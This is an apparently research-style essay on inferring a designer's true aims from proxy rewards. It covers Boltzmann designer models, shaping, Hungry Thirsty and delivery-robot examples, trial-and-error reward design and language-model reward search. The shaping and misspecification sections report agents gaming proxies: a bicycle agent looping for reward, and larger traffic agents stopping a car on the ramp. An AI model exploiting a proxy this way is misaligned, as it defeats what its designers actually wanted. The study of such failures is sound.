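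Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a less reliable robot, which chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward. Such a robot usually takes the better route but sometimes takes a worse one. In Situation 1, it would take the dirt route 88% of the time under the proxy "length and grass" and 12% of the time under "length only". At β = 1, the posterior probability is 0.14 for "length only" as the true reward and 0.43 for each of the other two, compared with 0.10 and 0.45 for a robot that never errs.

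If the robot is unreliable, the size of the penalty also matters. A grass weight of −20 makes the robot practically certain to take the dirt route, so a designer whose true weights are (−1, −2, 0) does better by exaggerating the penalty. Someone who took the −20 literally would wrongly conclude that she strongly dislikes grass.

A defect in the robot can make even more difference. Suppose its wheels slip on grass, so that the grass route in Situation 1 takes eight cells of travel instead of four, but its planner still counts four. The designer knows this, so if she only wants short trips, she now prefers the dirt route and gets the robot to take it by penalising grass. When she writes "length and grass" at β = 1, the posterior is 0.32 for "length only" and 0.34 for each of the others, so the proxy provides almost no evidence about whether she minds grass.

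Suppose she buys a robot with better wheels and copies the old reward onto it. In the earlier garden, where crossing two grass cells saves three cells of walking, the robot takes the shortcut if the probability of "length only" is above 0.25. If the new robot assumes that she wrote the reward for a robot like itself, it computes a probability of 0.10 and goes the long way round. If it knows that she wrote the reward for a robot with the old wheels, it computes 0.32 and takes the shortcut.

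### The optimal reward problem

The slipping robot's designer was right to penalise grass. She solved the optimal reward problem, which Singh and colleagues formalised in 2009. The agent is part of that problem, so a different agent may need a different reward even if the designer's measure of success stays the same. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the objective reward, which evaluates the agent's behaviour, from the reward the designer gives the agent to guide that behaviour.

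Sorg and colleagues showed how the best guiding reward depends on an agent's limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer's true reward is one point per worm. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead and may need to look as many as eight steps ahead to find a worm. When the worm is further away than the bird can plan, the true reward gives it no reason to prefer one direction to another. The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken from the same place, and searched for the best weights.

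The bonus sometimes helped birds with intermediate planning depths as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It did not help a bird that could not plan at all, or one that could plan eight or more steps ahead and already behaved optimally with the true reward.

In another experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but could not see the worm until reaching it. The best reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on trying something new. With this reward the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step. With the true reward it ate less than 0.00001, which was worse than moving at random (0.006). Someone who took the best reward literally would think that the designer cared mostly about variety, although she cared only about worms.

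### Three readings of a thirst penalty

The simulated animal from the first section lives in what researchers now call the Hungry Thirsty domain. Only time without hunger counts as success, but thirst prevents the animal from eating. A meal removes hunger for one time step, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The designer's true reward and the best one that Singh and colleagues found are:

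| State | True reward | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Researchers usually write the two columns as [0, 0, 1, 1] and [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. The animal learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward for each action in each state and revises the estimates with experience. The estimates start close to zero. Rewards that were zero except when the animal was fed did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that small negative rewards encourage exploration by making actions the animal has tried look worse than those it hasn't.

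Suppose we try to infer the designer's values from the second column alone. If we read it literally, she has odd tastes, because she slightly prefers a hungry animal not to be thirsty but strongly prefers a fed animal to be thirsty.

A model that assumes a perfect planner explains these numbers better. The animal can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and whether thirst returns during the meal is random. Each meal therefore earns 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 on average, whatever the animal does, so the gap between 1.0 and 0.5 doesn't affect its choices. The thirst penalty doesn't affect them much either, because a perfect planner would go back and forth between food and water anyway. Even if they were 16 steps apart, a trip from the water would earn about 1.0 from meals and lose about 0.3 to extra thirst. A Boltzmann-rational designer would then be about equally likely to write either column.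 From this model, we can infer that she wants the animal fed, but not whether she also minds thirst. If we add the assumption that she writes no term without a reason, we can infer that she does mind it.

Using a model that accounts for the learner's limits leads to almost the opposite conclusion. A flawless designer who cares only about meals would write exactly this column, because it was the best available for this animal. Other rewards in the search kept the animal free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too rarely. A designer who valued quenched thirst for its own sake would have preferred one of those. So for this learner, a small thirst penalty is some evidence that the designer does not care much about thirst itself.

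Singh and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment, where food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half of the animal's life. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised a hungry animal less while a box was half open, so the animal practised opening boxes long before they contained food. Someone who took this reward as a literal statement of the designer's goals would wrongly conclude that the designer valued open boxes.

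### Shaping

Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster, a practice known as shaping. These rewards can change what the agent ends up doing. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress towards a goal and found that it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever.

The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose its designer gives it three points for every step that brings it closer to its destination. If the robot steps away and back again, it loses two points for length and gains three for the step back. It gains a point each time, so it can keep adding points without ever arriving. If the designer also deducts three points for every step away, the robot no longer gains from this loop.

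Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from s to s′:

added reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies reward for each step it waits. If γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel along any route, leaving only the final potential minus the starting potential. If the delivery robot's potential is −3 times its distance to the destination and it starts four cells away, every complete route gains 12 points. Under "length and grass" in Situation 1, the scores change from −8 and −6 to 4 and 6, and the robot still takes the dirt route.

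Shaping of this form never changes the optimal policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other addition to the reward may change it, unless we know more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-values. The potentials therefore hint at which states are promising, and they reflect what the designer believes about the task rather than what she wants from it. They do not affect an inference that assumes a perfect planner, because such a planner behaves the same way with shaped and unshaped rewards.

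The thirst penalty doesn't have this form. The animal receives the extra 0.04 at every hungry step without thirst, whereas a potential would add reward once when thirst ends and subtract it when thirst returns. This is why too large a penalty could keep the animal from eating. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics also use simpler shaping without the guarantee. So a robot interpreting a designer's reward can't assume that the extra terms leave the optimal policy unchanged.

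### How much does a good reward depend on the learner?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this dependence in the Hungry Thirsty domain. They call a reward overfit to a learner if it beats some alternative with that learner but loses to that alternative across a wider range of learners. To find out how common overfitting is, they gave each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded rewards that obviously encouraged the animal to stay at the water, which left 5,196.

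They trained ten Q-learners on each reward, in 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, and counted the steps without hunger. They then varied γ and the learning rate, which determines how far each new experience shifts the learner's estimates. They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). They used only 107 rewards for this comparison because the neural networks take much longer to train. These rewards came from a study of expert designers in the same domain.

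For each pair of learners, they ranked the rewards by each learner's performance and computed Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Number of rewards | Learners compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
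| 5,196 | γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |

We can infer very little about how well a reward works for one learner from how well it works for another. For some rewards, the difference was huge. Agents trained with [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. Booth and colleagues confirmed this difference by training 1,000 more agents in each condition.

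The correlations are harder to interpret. If many of the rewards fail with every learner, their order is mostly noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Changing γ also changes the agent's objective, not just how it learns. At γ = 0.5, a meal ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of a meal now. Changing the learning rate is a cleaner test because it does not change the objective, and the correlation there was still only 0.11.

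The best reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] for the learner with γ = 0.99 and [−1, −1, 0, 1] for the learner with γ = 0.5. Neither penalises thirst in a hungry animal, so the task itself did not require the penalty that worked best for Singh and colleagues in 2009. Their animal lived for 75,000 steps, whereas these learners had 400,000, and perhaps the longer training made guidance towards water less useful. The reward for γ = 0.5 also favours a fed animal that isn't thirsty, the reverse of the 2009 reward. Someone who read all three rewards as literal statements of the designers' aims would attribute three different sets of values to designers who all wanted [0, 0, 1, 1].

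Some rewards are less fragile. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward for an agent in a maze with a dark room, where it could not tell two locations apart. When they moved the same agent to a maze with a strong fan, it earned 0.078 points per step with that reward, compared with 0.081 with one tuned to the new maze. They also varied how finely an agent represented the position of a swinging two-part arm, and nearly the same reward was best at every resolution. These rewards used features that addressed a known weakness of the agent, such as a penalty for places that it predicted badly. The four numbers in the Hungry Thirsty rewards are less directly connected to the learner's weaknesses. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain.

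### Rewards for today's learners

To identify the learner a reward was written for, we would need to know its implementation settings as well as its algorithm. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) collects cases in which settings such as the network architecture, the optimiser or the scale of the rewards explained more of an algorithm's performance than its mathematics did. A designer who tunes a reward by watching results also tunes it to these settings.

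Automated designers also judge a reward by training a learner on it. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model receives earlier reward programs and records of how a policy trained on them performed, including success rates, episode lengths and the value of each reward component. It then writes a reward meant to achieve a higher task score. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) tries to reduce the number of training runs needed to judge candidate rewards. In both systems, the resulting reward may contain terms that are there only because the learner used to test it needed them.

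*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a teacher who knows the optimal policy and adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. Rewards for the same task therefore differ between learners that start with different policies, and they change as each learner improves. To interpret one of these rewards, we need to know which learner received it and at what stage of training.

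Developers commonly judge a reward model for training language models by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be very slow even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. This happens when it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the language model is currently likely to produce, which leaves very little signal for improving the model. The minimum training time grows with the inverse of the cube root of the variance of those scores, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer.

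Because the variance in reward depends on which answers a language model tends to give, a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another. Razin and colleagues' proofs comparing reward models assume a simplified language model that stores a separate number for every possible answer, but their experiments used ordinary language models with up to eight billion parameters. In those experiments, training on a proxy could produce better results than training on the true reward. A developer who knows this might deliberately choose a less accurate reward model, and we would then be wrong to treat its errors as her preferences.

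Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, describes two different rewards with the same purpose. The agents had to find keys and open doors in small simulated rooms. In addition to the reward for solving the task, they could earn extra reward for seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. Two automated searches, one evolutionary and one random, tuned this extra reward for the same PPO learner on the same two tasks. Tests found no significant difference between the two winning rewards on those tasks. The evolutionary search's reward put its largest weight, 0.97, on dropping objects, while the random search's reward very slightly penalised it. Someone who took both rewards as literal statements of what the designer wanted would reach opposite conclusions about whether she wanted objects dropped, when she only wanted the tasks solved.

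In Metoyer, the extra reward worked like hunger, in that each event satisfied a need and the agent received reward for the relief. After the search, Metoyer also retrained agents with the evolutionary reward and a new action that satisfied all the needs at once without doing anything useful. Average success during training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The reward had suited an agent that could satisfy its needs only by doing something useful, so an agent model has to include the actions that the designer thought were available.

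### When the designer is wrong about the agent

A designer can also underestimate her agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different capability on nine flawed proxies. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in four cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent's neural network reached a certain size. One proxy rewarded average speed, as in the previous section's traffic example. Agents with smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, but agents with larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the traffic on the highway never had to slow down.

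If the designer had tested that proxy on an agent with a small network, the proxy would have been reasonable evidence that she wanted short commutes. An agent with a larger network could still recover her aim by working out how the smaller agent would have optimised the reward. It would misread her aim if it assumed that she had foreseen its own cleverer solution. Inferring her aim therefore requires a model of the agent she had in mind, which may be neither the agent interpreting the reward nor any agent that exists.

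For the delivery robot, such a mistake could explain a missing lava penalty even if the designer had foreseen the lava. Suppose she considers both situations and can write any of the three proxies, but wrongly believes that the robot has a safety device that keeps it off lava. She then expects it to take the dirt route in Situation 2 whatever she writes, so that situation doesn't affect her choice. If she writes "length and grass" at β = 1 and the robot assumes she held this belief, the posterior is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, the same as when she considered only Situation 1, and the robot takes the detour. If it instead assumes she knew it had no such device, the probability of "length, grass and lava" is 0.001 and it crosses the lava.

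Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for a problem similar to discovering what a robot's designer believes. In their problem, people control a machine whose behaviour they misunderstand, so they act in ways that look like mistakes but would be nearly optimal if the machine worked as they think. The method first uses a person's actions on tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs about the machine under which those actions would have been most sensible. It then keeps those beliefs fixed and uses them to infer what she wants in a new task.

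In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from such misguided users, while the two-step method recovered accurate ones. Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with small thrusters. The beliefs that best explained their play corresponded to a slower game than the real one. The program then replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. This is indirect evidence that the program had learned the players' beliefs, since nobody could observe those beliefs directly.

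The first step would be to ask the reward designer for proxies for goals that the robot already knows. Suppose she is asked to keep the robot off lava in both gardens, and she writes "length and grass". At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives this answer a probability of 47% if she believes in the safety device and 0.09% if she doesn't, so a single answer is evidence of about 500 to 1 that she holds the false belief. The real evidence would be weaker, because people forget penalties more often than the formula predicts.

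One known goal may not be enough to infer a designer's beliefs about the agent. Reddy and colleagues warn that a person's behaviour on a single task is consistent with the belief that every action leads straight to the best outcome. Similarly, a designer could have written any proxy if she believed the robot would do what she wanted regardless. Reddy and colleagues address this by using several tasks, or by assuming that the person's beliefs are close to the truth. They also tried inferring beliefs and rewards together, without known goals, which did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. A robot with a single proxy for an unknown goal must also infer both together, unless the designer has recorded which agent she wrote the proxy for.

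## What if the reward was found by trial and error?

A designer seldom knows what a learning agent will do with a reward until she has tried it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes how designers usually test and tune a reward until they are satisfied. The Boltzmann-rational designer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead chooses as if she had compared every candidate. A designer who works by trial and error has seen only the few rewards she tried, so the reward she settles on also depends on where she started and when she stopped.

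### A search in five steps

To turn this procedure into a designer model, we need a starting reward, a test, a judgement, an edit and a stopping rule. Suppose the delivery robot's designer works like this:

1. She starts from "length only".
2. She runs the robot in Situation 1.
3. She judges how many points of true reward its route loses compared with the best route available.
4. If the gap is more than one point, she adds the next penalty on her list (grass, then lava) and tests again.
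5. She stops as soon as the gap is one point or less.

If she wants "length only", the robot's grass route is worth −4 to her, which is the best she can get, so she stops at once. If she wants "length and grass", the grass route is worth −8 and the dirt route −6, so she adds the grass penalty, sees the robot switch to the dirt route, and stops. A designer who wants "length, grass and lava" sees the same routes and values them the same way, so she stops at the same point. The three designers therefore write "length and grass" with probabilities 0, 1 and 1, and the posterior is 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

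Now suppose she inherits "length and grass" from a colleague and tolerates a gap of three points. If she wants "length only", the dirt route loses her two points, which is too little for her to change the reward. The other two designers already have the route they want. All three leave the reward alone, so the posterior is one third each and the robot learns nothing from the proxy.

This result requires both changes. A designer who inherits the reward but tolerates only one point removes the grass penalty if she wants "length only", which brings the posterior back to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A designer who starts from "length only" and tolerates three points never adds anything, so if a robot assumes this kind of search and then reads "length and grass", its model of the designer must be wrong.

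Usually the robot won't know the starting reward or the tolerance. Suppose half of all designers start from "length only" and half inherit "length and grass", and that in each group half tolerate one point and half tolerate three. A designer who wants "length only" ends up with "length and grass" 25% of the time, and the other two kinds of designer end up with it 75% of the time. The posterior is 0.14 for "length only" and 0.43 for each of the other two rewards. Assuming a Boltzmann-rational designer with β = 1 gives a similar posterior of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, although no designer in this version chooses at random.

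This search model is an illustration, not a published method. The closest published model seems to be Jeon and colleagues' satisficing chooser, who meets a threshold on average but has no starting point and considers her options in no particular order.

### Where searching differs from choosing

The two kinds of model give different posteriors when the designer doesn't care which route is taken. Under the fourth possible true reward, (−1, −1, 0), both routes in Situation 1 are worth −6. If the designer chooses from all three proxies, this reward has a posterior of 0.25 in the limit of high β. If she starts from "length only", its posterior is zero, because she would never have added a grass penalty without a reason. If she instead inherited "length and grass" and tolerates one point, she had no reason to remove the penalty either, and the posterior is one third for each reward except "length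 only". The starting proxy matters because a term the designer added is evidence that she had a complaint, while a term she left in place is only evidence that she had none.

The search model also removes an oddity of the Boltzmann model, in which a designer who considers only Situation 1 is as likely to include the lava penalty as to leave it out. If she starts her search from "length only", she stops after adding the grass penalty and never adds the lava penalty. A robot given "length, grass and lava" can infer that she tested some other situation or that the lava penalty was there when she started.

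A robot can also learn from the numbers in a reward found this way, though not by taking them literally. Suppose the designer starts with no grass penalty and strengthens it by 0.4 at a time. In Situation 1, any penalty stronger than −1 produces the dirt route, so she stops at −1.2 whether her true weight is −2 or −20. A robot that took −1.2 literally would use the shortcut in the garden where crossing two grass cells saves three cells of walking, because it would lose only 2.4 points on the grass. But a designer whose true weight was milder than −1.5 would have lost at most one point on the grass route in Situation 1 and would never have edited the reward. A robot that knows how she searched can therefore infer that her true weight is stronger than −1.5, so it goes the long way round.

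This model also has a practical advantage, because the robot no longer needs to compute the Boltzmann formula's enormous normalising sum. To compute the likelihood of a search, the robot replays the search for each candidate true reward and plans only under the proxies that come up along the way. If some steps are random, it replays the search many times and counts how often the search ends at the proxy it was given. However, the robot needs to know much more about how the designer works.

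### What a record of edits adds

Much of that knowledge could come from a log of every version of the reward. Suppose again that half of all designers tolerate one point and half tolerate three, and that the robot can read this log. If the log contains "length only" followed by "length and grass", the posterior is 0, 0.5 and 0.5, because a designer who wanted "length only" would have kept the first version. If the log contains only "length and grass", the final proxy is the same, but the posterior is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

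A log of the designer's tests can help the robot infer whether she minds lava. Suppose she inherited "length and grass", ran the robot in both situations and changed nothing. A designer who minds lava would have edited the reward after seeing the robot lose seven points in Situation 2, because that loss exceeds both tolerances. The posterior becomes 0.33, 0.67 and 0, with the 0 on "length, grass and lava", so the robot can cross the lava. Without the second test, the same unedited reward leaves "length, grass and lava" at 0.4, and the robot takes the detour.

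All of this assumes that the designer wanted the same thing throughout. Knox and colleagues regard trial and error as legitimate in two cases. In the first, the designer is tuning a shaping reward, which they consider part of the solution rather than the problem. In the second, watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of good performance, and she edits the reward only to match that new understanding. For example, she may not have known that she minded flattened grass until she saw some. The early entries in her log are then evidence about an aim she has since given up, and a robot that gives them the same weight as the later ones will misjudge what she wants now.

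### How practitioners search

Trial and error is common. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had used it for their most recent reward function. Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers who had published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. All eight groups that explained how they designed their rewards had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or features by hand until they were satisfied with how the car drove. Both samples are small, and the second includes only groups that replied, but neither gives evidence that designers compare all their options.

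Designers can catch some mistakes by watching the agent. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving rewards, such as one that lets a car collect points by circling forever, and they suspect this is because designers who see such behaviour during trial and error change the reward. But faults that don't show up in the car's behaviour survive. Knox and colleagues compared an imaginary trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the crash a higher score. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

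It is hard to believe that any of these researchers wanted that, although one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. Trial and error is a plausible explanation. As Knox and colleagues acknowledge, a heavy collision penalty can teach a car that still drives badly not to move at all. A designer who sees a motionless car may lower the penalty until the car moves, and she has no reason to raise it again once the car drives well. The low penalty would then be left over from early in training. Knox and colleagues didn't check whether the designers chose their weights this way.

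Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for the Hungry Thirsty domain, where an animal must drink before it can eat. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, train agents, and submit their best combination. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two participants tried just one.

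About half of the participants named a specific fault at least once before changing the reward, which fits the judgement and edit steps of the search model. One, for example, realised that the agent was avoiding a penalty it would incur on the way back to the water. Others guessed, including one who filled in "some arbitrary small value". The stopping rule fits less well, because participants typically kept editing after they had written a reward that expressed the task correctly. The experiment encouraged this: everyone had to train at least three agents, the ten best performers earned a $10 bonus, and the session ended after an hour whether or not participants were satisfied. Designers with a looser deadline and no competitors might stop sooner.

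Booth and colleagues called a submitted reward valid if a near-perfect planner following it would keep the animal fed as much as one following the true reward. They checked this with food and water in adjacent corners (the easy layout) and in opposite corners (the hard layout). They had made the grid smaller after the first 12 participants struggled.

| Grid | Valid in easy layouts | Valid in hard layouts |
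|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| 4 × 4 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The familiar problem of anticipated situations can't fully explain these failures, though they look like an example of it. Mindermann and colleagues warn that trial and error only guarantees good behaviour in the training environment, but here the program moved the food and water at random before each training run. In 4 of the 12 possible placements they were in opposite corners, which was the hard layout. Someone who trained four agents had only about a 20% chance of never training one on that layout, yet 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed there.

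Part of the explanation may be that participants watched agents that were still learning, whereas the validity check used a planner. One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives half a point per step to an animal that is hungry but not thirsty. In the hard layout, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry and collect the half point. An agent that hasn't yet learned to do this can look sensible. (Many participants also made a different mistake, setting the numbers by how good each state seemed in itself.) Knox and colleagues suspect a related problem, that designers train the final agent for longer than the ones they tested. A search model should therefore include the agent as it was when the designer tested the reward.

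Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, counting only the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Participants were classed as overfitting if a reward they had tried earlier did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward kept the animal fed for 138,092 steps of training and the submitted one for 1,031.

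The 68% is less bad than it sounds, because rankings of rewards in this domain hardly agree from one algorithm to another. If three algorithms ranked four rewards in unrelated ways, a given reward would come first under all three only once in 64 times, however carefully the designer had searched. The actual test was more lenient because it ignored small differences, but it also replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings with standard ones. So the 68% reflects the learners at least as much as the designers. Someone inferring a designer's aims from a log therefore can't assume that a reward she rejected expressed those aims less well, because it may only have suited her learner less.

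A longer log isn't a sign of a better reward either. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, until they were satisfied. Training an agent after each change would have taken too long, so participants checked pairs of video clips to see whether their reward gave a higher score to the clip an expert preferred. Six also saw a number summarising the agreement, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

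Participants with the summary adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and those without it 50 times. Agents later trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the summary and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). With five people in the second group, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 are only possible if one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four almost never did. Those four also stopped when they were satisfied. The groups differed in what they could see when they judged their rewards, so a robot that estimates how careful a designer was should look at her tests before it counts her edits.

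### Revisions as successive evidence

He and Dragan, whose robot picks environments for the designer to test, also built the designer's trial and error into the robot's inference. In ordinary practice, as they describe it, whenever the designer's reward fails in an environment, she adds that environment to her set and writes another reward, and the robot treats the latest reward as the true one. Their robot instead treats each reward as further evidence about the true one.

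They describe this as a decision problem in which the robot can't observe everything. The state consists of the environments so far and the designer's true reward, which stays hidden. The robot's action is to add an environment, and what it observes in return is her next proxy. Ideally it would choose the environments that lead to the best behaviour in use, but it doesn't know where it will be used, so it settles for the most informative one, looking one step ahead. After each new proxy it updates its beliefs:

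new belief in a true reward ∝ old belief × P(new proxy | true reward, all environments so far)

The last factor is the single-choice Boltzmann likelihood for several situations, so each step of the loop is still a choice from the whole candidate set. The model includes the sequence of revisions but not the search that led to each one.

For the delivery robot at β = 1, a single question about Situation 2 largely settles whether the designer cares about lava. The probability of "length, grass and lava" rises from 0.45 to 0.96 if she adds the lava penalty and drops to 0.001 if she leaves the reward as it is.

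The other probabilities are less trustworthy. He and Dragan assume that each proxy is independent of the earlier ones once we know the true reward, although the designer writes each proxy for the old environments as well as the new one. Suppose she sees three gardens in turn, all like Situation 1, and keeps "length and grass" each time. The first garden affects all three updates, the second garden two of them and the third garden one, so the robot counts six judgements from three gardens. The probability it ends up giving "length only" depends heavily on how it counts:

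| What the robot assumes | Posterior for "length only" |
|---|---|
| She chose once, for the first garden, and never reconsidered | 0.10 |
| She chose separately for each garden | 0.006 |
| She chose once, for all three gardens together | 0.002 |
| She chose afresh each time, for all gardens so far | 0.00002 |

The last row is He and Dragan's update for a designer who writes one reward for everything. It would be correct if she forgot her previous reward and started from scratch at each step. But a designer who searches starts from her previous reward. If she tolerates a gap of three points, she would keep an inherited "length and grass" in all three gardens even if she wanted "length only", so the repetition adds no information about what she wants. He and Dragan also offer an update for designers who write a separate reward for each new environment. This update corresponds to the second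 row and counts every garden once.

New features raise a similar difficulty. He and Dragan let the designer add a feature partway through, after which the robot recomputes its beliefs from all her proxies. The normalising sums for the early proxies now include rewards that use the new feature, as if she could have used it from the start. If an early garden contained lava and she gained a way to penalise it only later, the robot will first count the missing penalty as a deliberate choice, and her later proxies will have to outweigh that.

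People who correct robots by hand face the same problem of connected choices. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries, where a person can push only one arm at a time. When she pushes one arm away from an obstacle, it moves closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag, so she then has to correct the other arm. A robot that treats the two pushes as independent infers from the first push that she wants the bag squeezed.

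Li and colleagues solve this by giving a probability to the whole sequence of corrections. The probability grows exponentially with a weighted sum of the true rewards of the robot's motions after each correction, with less weight on earlier ones, minus a penalty for the person's effort. A candidate true reward is therefore less likely if it would have made some of the corrections pointless. In their experiments with people, the robot learned better this way than by treating corrections separately or by looking only at the final motion. A designer's edit history could have a likelihood of the same form, in which every edit takes effort and she makes one only when she expects it to help. The five-step search assumes this outright, while the likelihood would express it in probabilities. Nobody seems to have tried this on rewards.

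He and Dragan tested their method on a simplified driving task. With simulated designers, it led to better behaviour than choosing the next environment at random or choosing the one with the most traffic and obstacles nearby. They then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds, and checked the resulting cars against seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The cars broke the fewest rules when the method had picked the environments. In one environment that the method proposed, the car crashed on a rather empty road with two other vehicles. In some of the environments that the experts rated most likely to be edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any rule. These results are good evidence that the method finds revealing situations, but they provide little evidence about independence, since a robot that is far too confident can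 still pick good questions and be confident of roughly the right reward.

### When the designer is a language model

The robot has to guess how a human designer searched for a reward, but when a language model writes the reward, the search procedure is a program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces 14 published methods, most of which follow the same loop. The language model writes candidate rewards as code. The system may screen out faulty ones, then trains a policy on each of the rest, scores the policies, and selects which rewards to revise in the next round. In one run on a button-pressing task, a method called Eureka generated eight rewards. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced a policy that never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model statistics on each component of that reward, and the model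 then wrote a revised version.

In principle, we could compute the likelihood of a reward by rerunning such a search with different aims. A typical search in the benchmark trains 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, so comparing three possible aims with 100 simulated searches each would mean training 12,000 policies. That is feasible for a small simulated task, but not for a long list of possible aims.

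The designer in the five-step model stops when the behaviour is good enough, but most of these search programs stop when they have used up their rounds and return the best reward they found. Suppose a program has time for two tests. It tries "length only" and then "length and grass", each in both situations, and returns whichever has the higher total score. If the aim is "length, grass and lava", the totals are −21 and −19, so it returns "length and grass" even though the robot crossed the lava both times. A robot that accounts for the two-test limit gives "length only" a posterior probability of 0 and the other two aims 0.5 each, so it takes the detour. With a third test, the program would have found the lava penalty and kept it. A robot that assumed the program could choose freely among all three proxies would therefore give "length, grass and lava" a probability of 0.001 and drive across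 the lava.

Some programs record why they made an edit. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) follows one reward for unlocking a door through two revisions. In response to feedback, the language model first wrote a reward for rotation and adjusted the weights. It then added a large reward for completing the task and a bonus for closing the gripper, after which the success rate rose significantly. The system of Lee and colleagues goes further by dividing the instruction into subtasks, scoring each one from video with a model that interprets images, and recording what went wrong, such as a humanoid robot repeatedly throwing a package it should push gently. A person who later finds a penalty for fast-moving packages in the code can look up the complaint behind it. Human designers rarely leave such notes. However, the list of subtasks can also change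 between rounds, so the aim may shift as it does with people.

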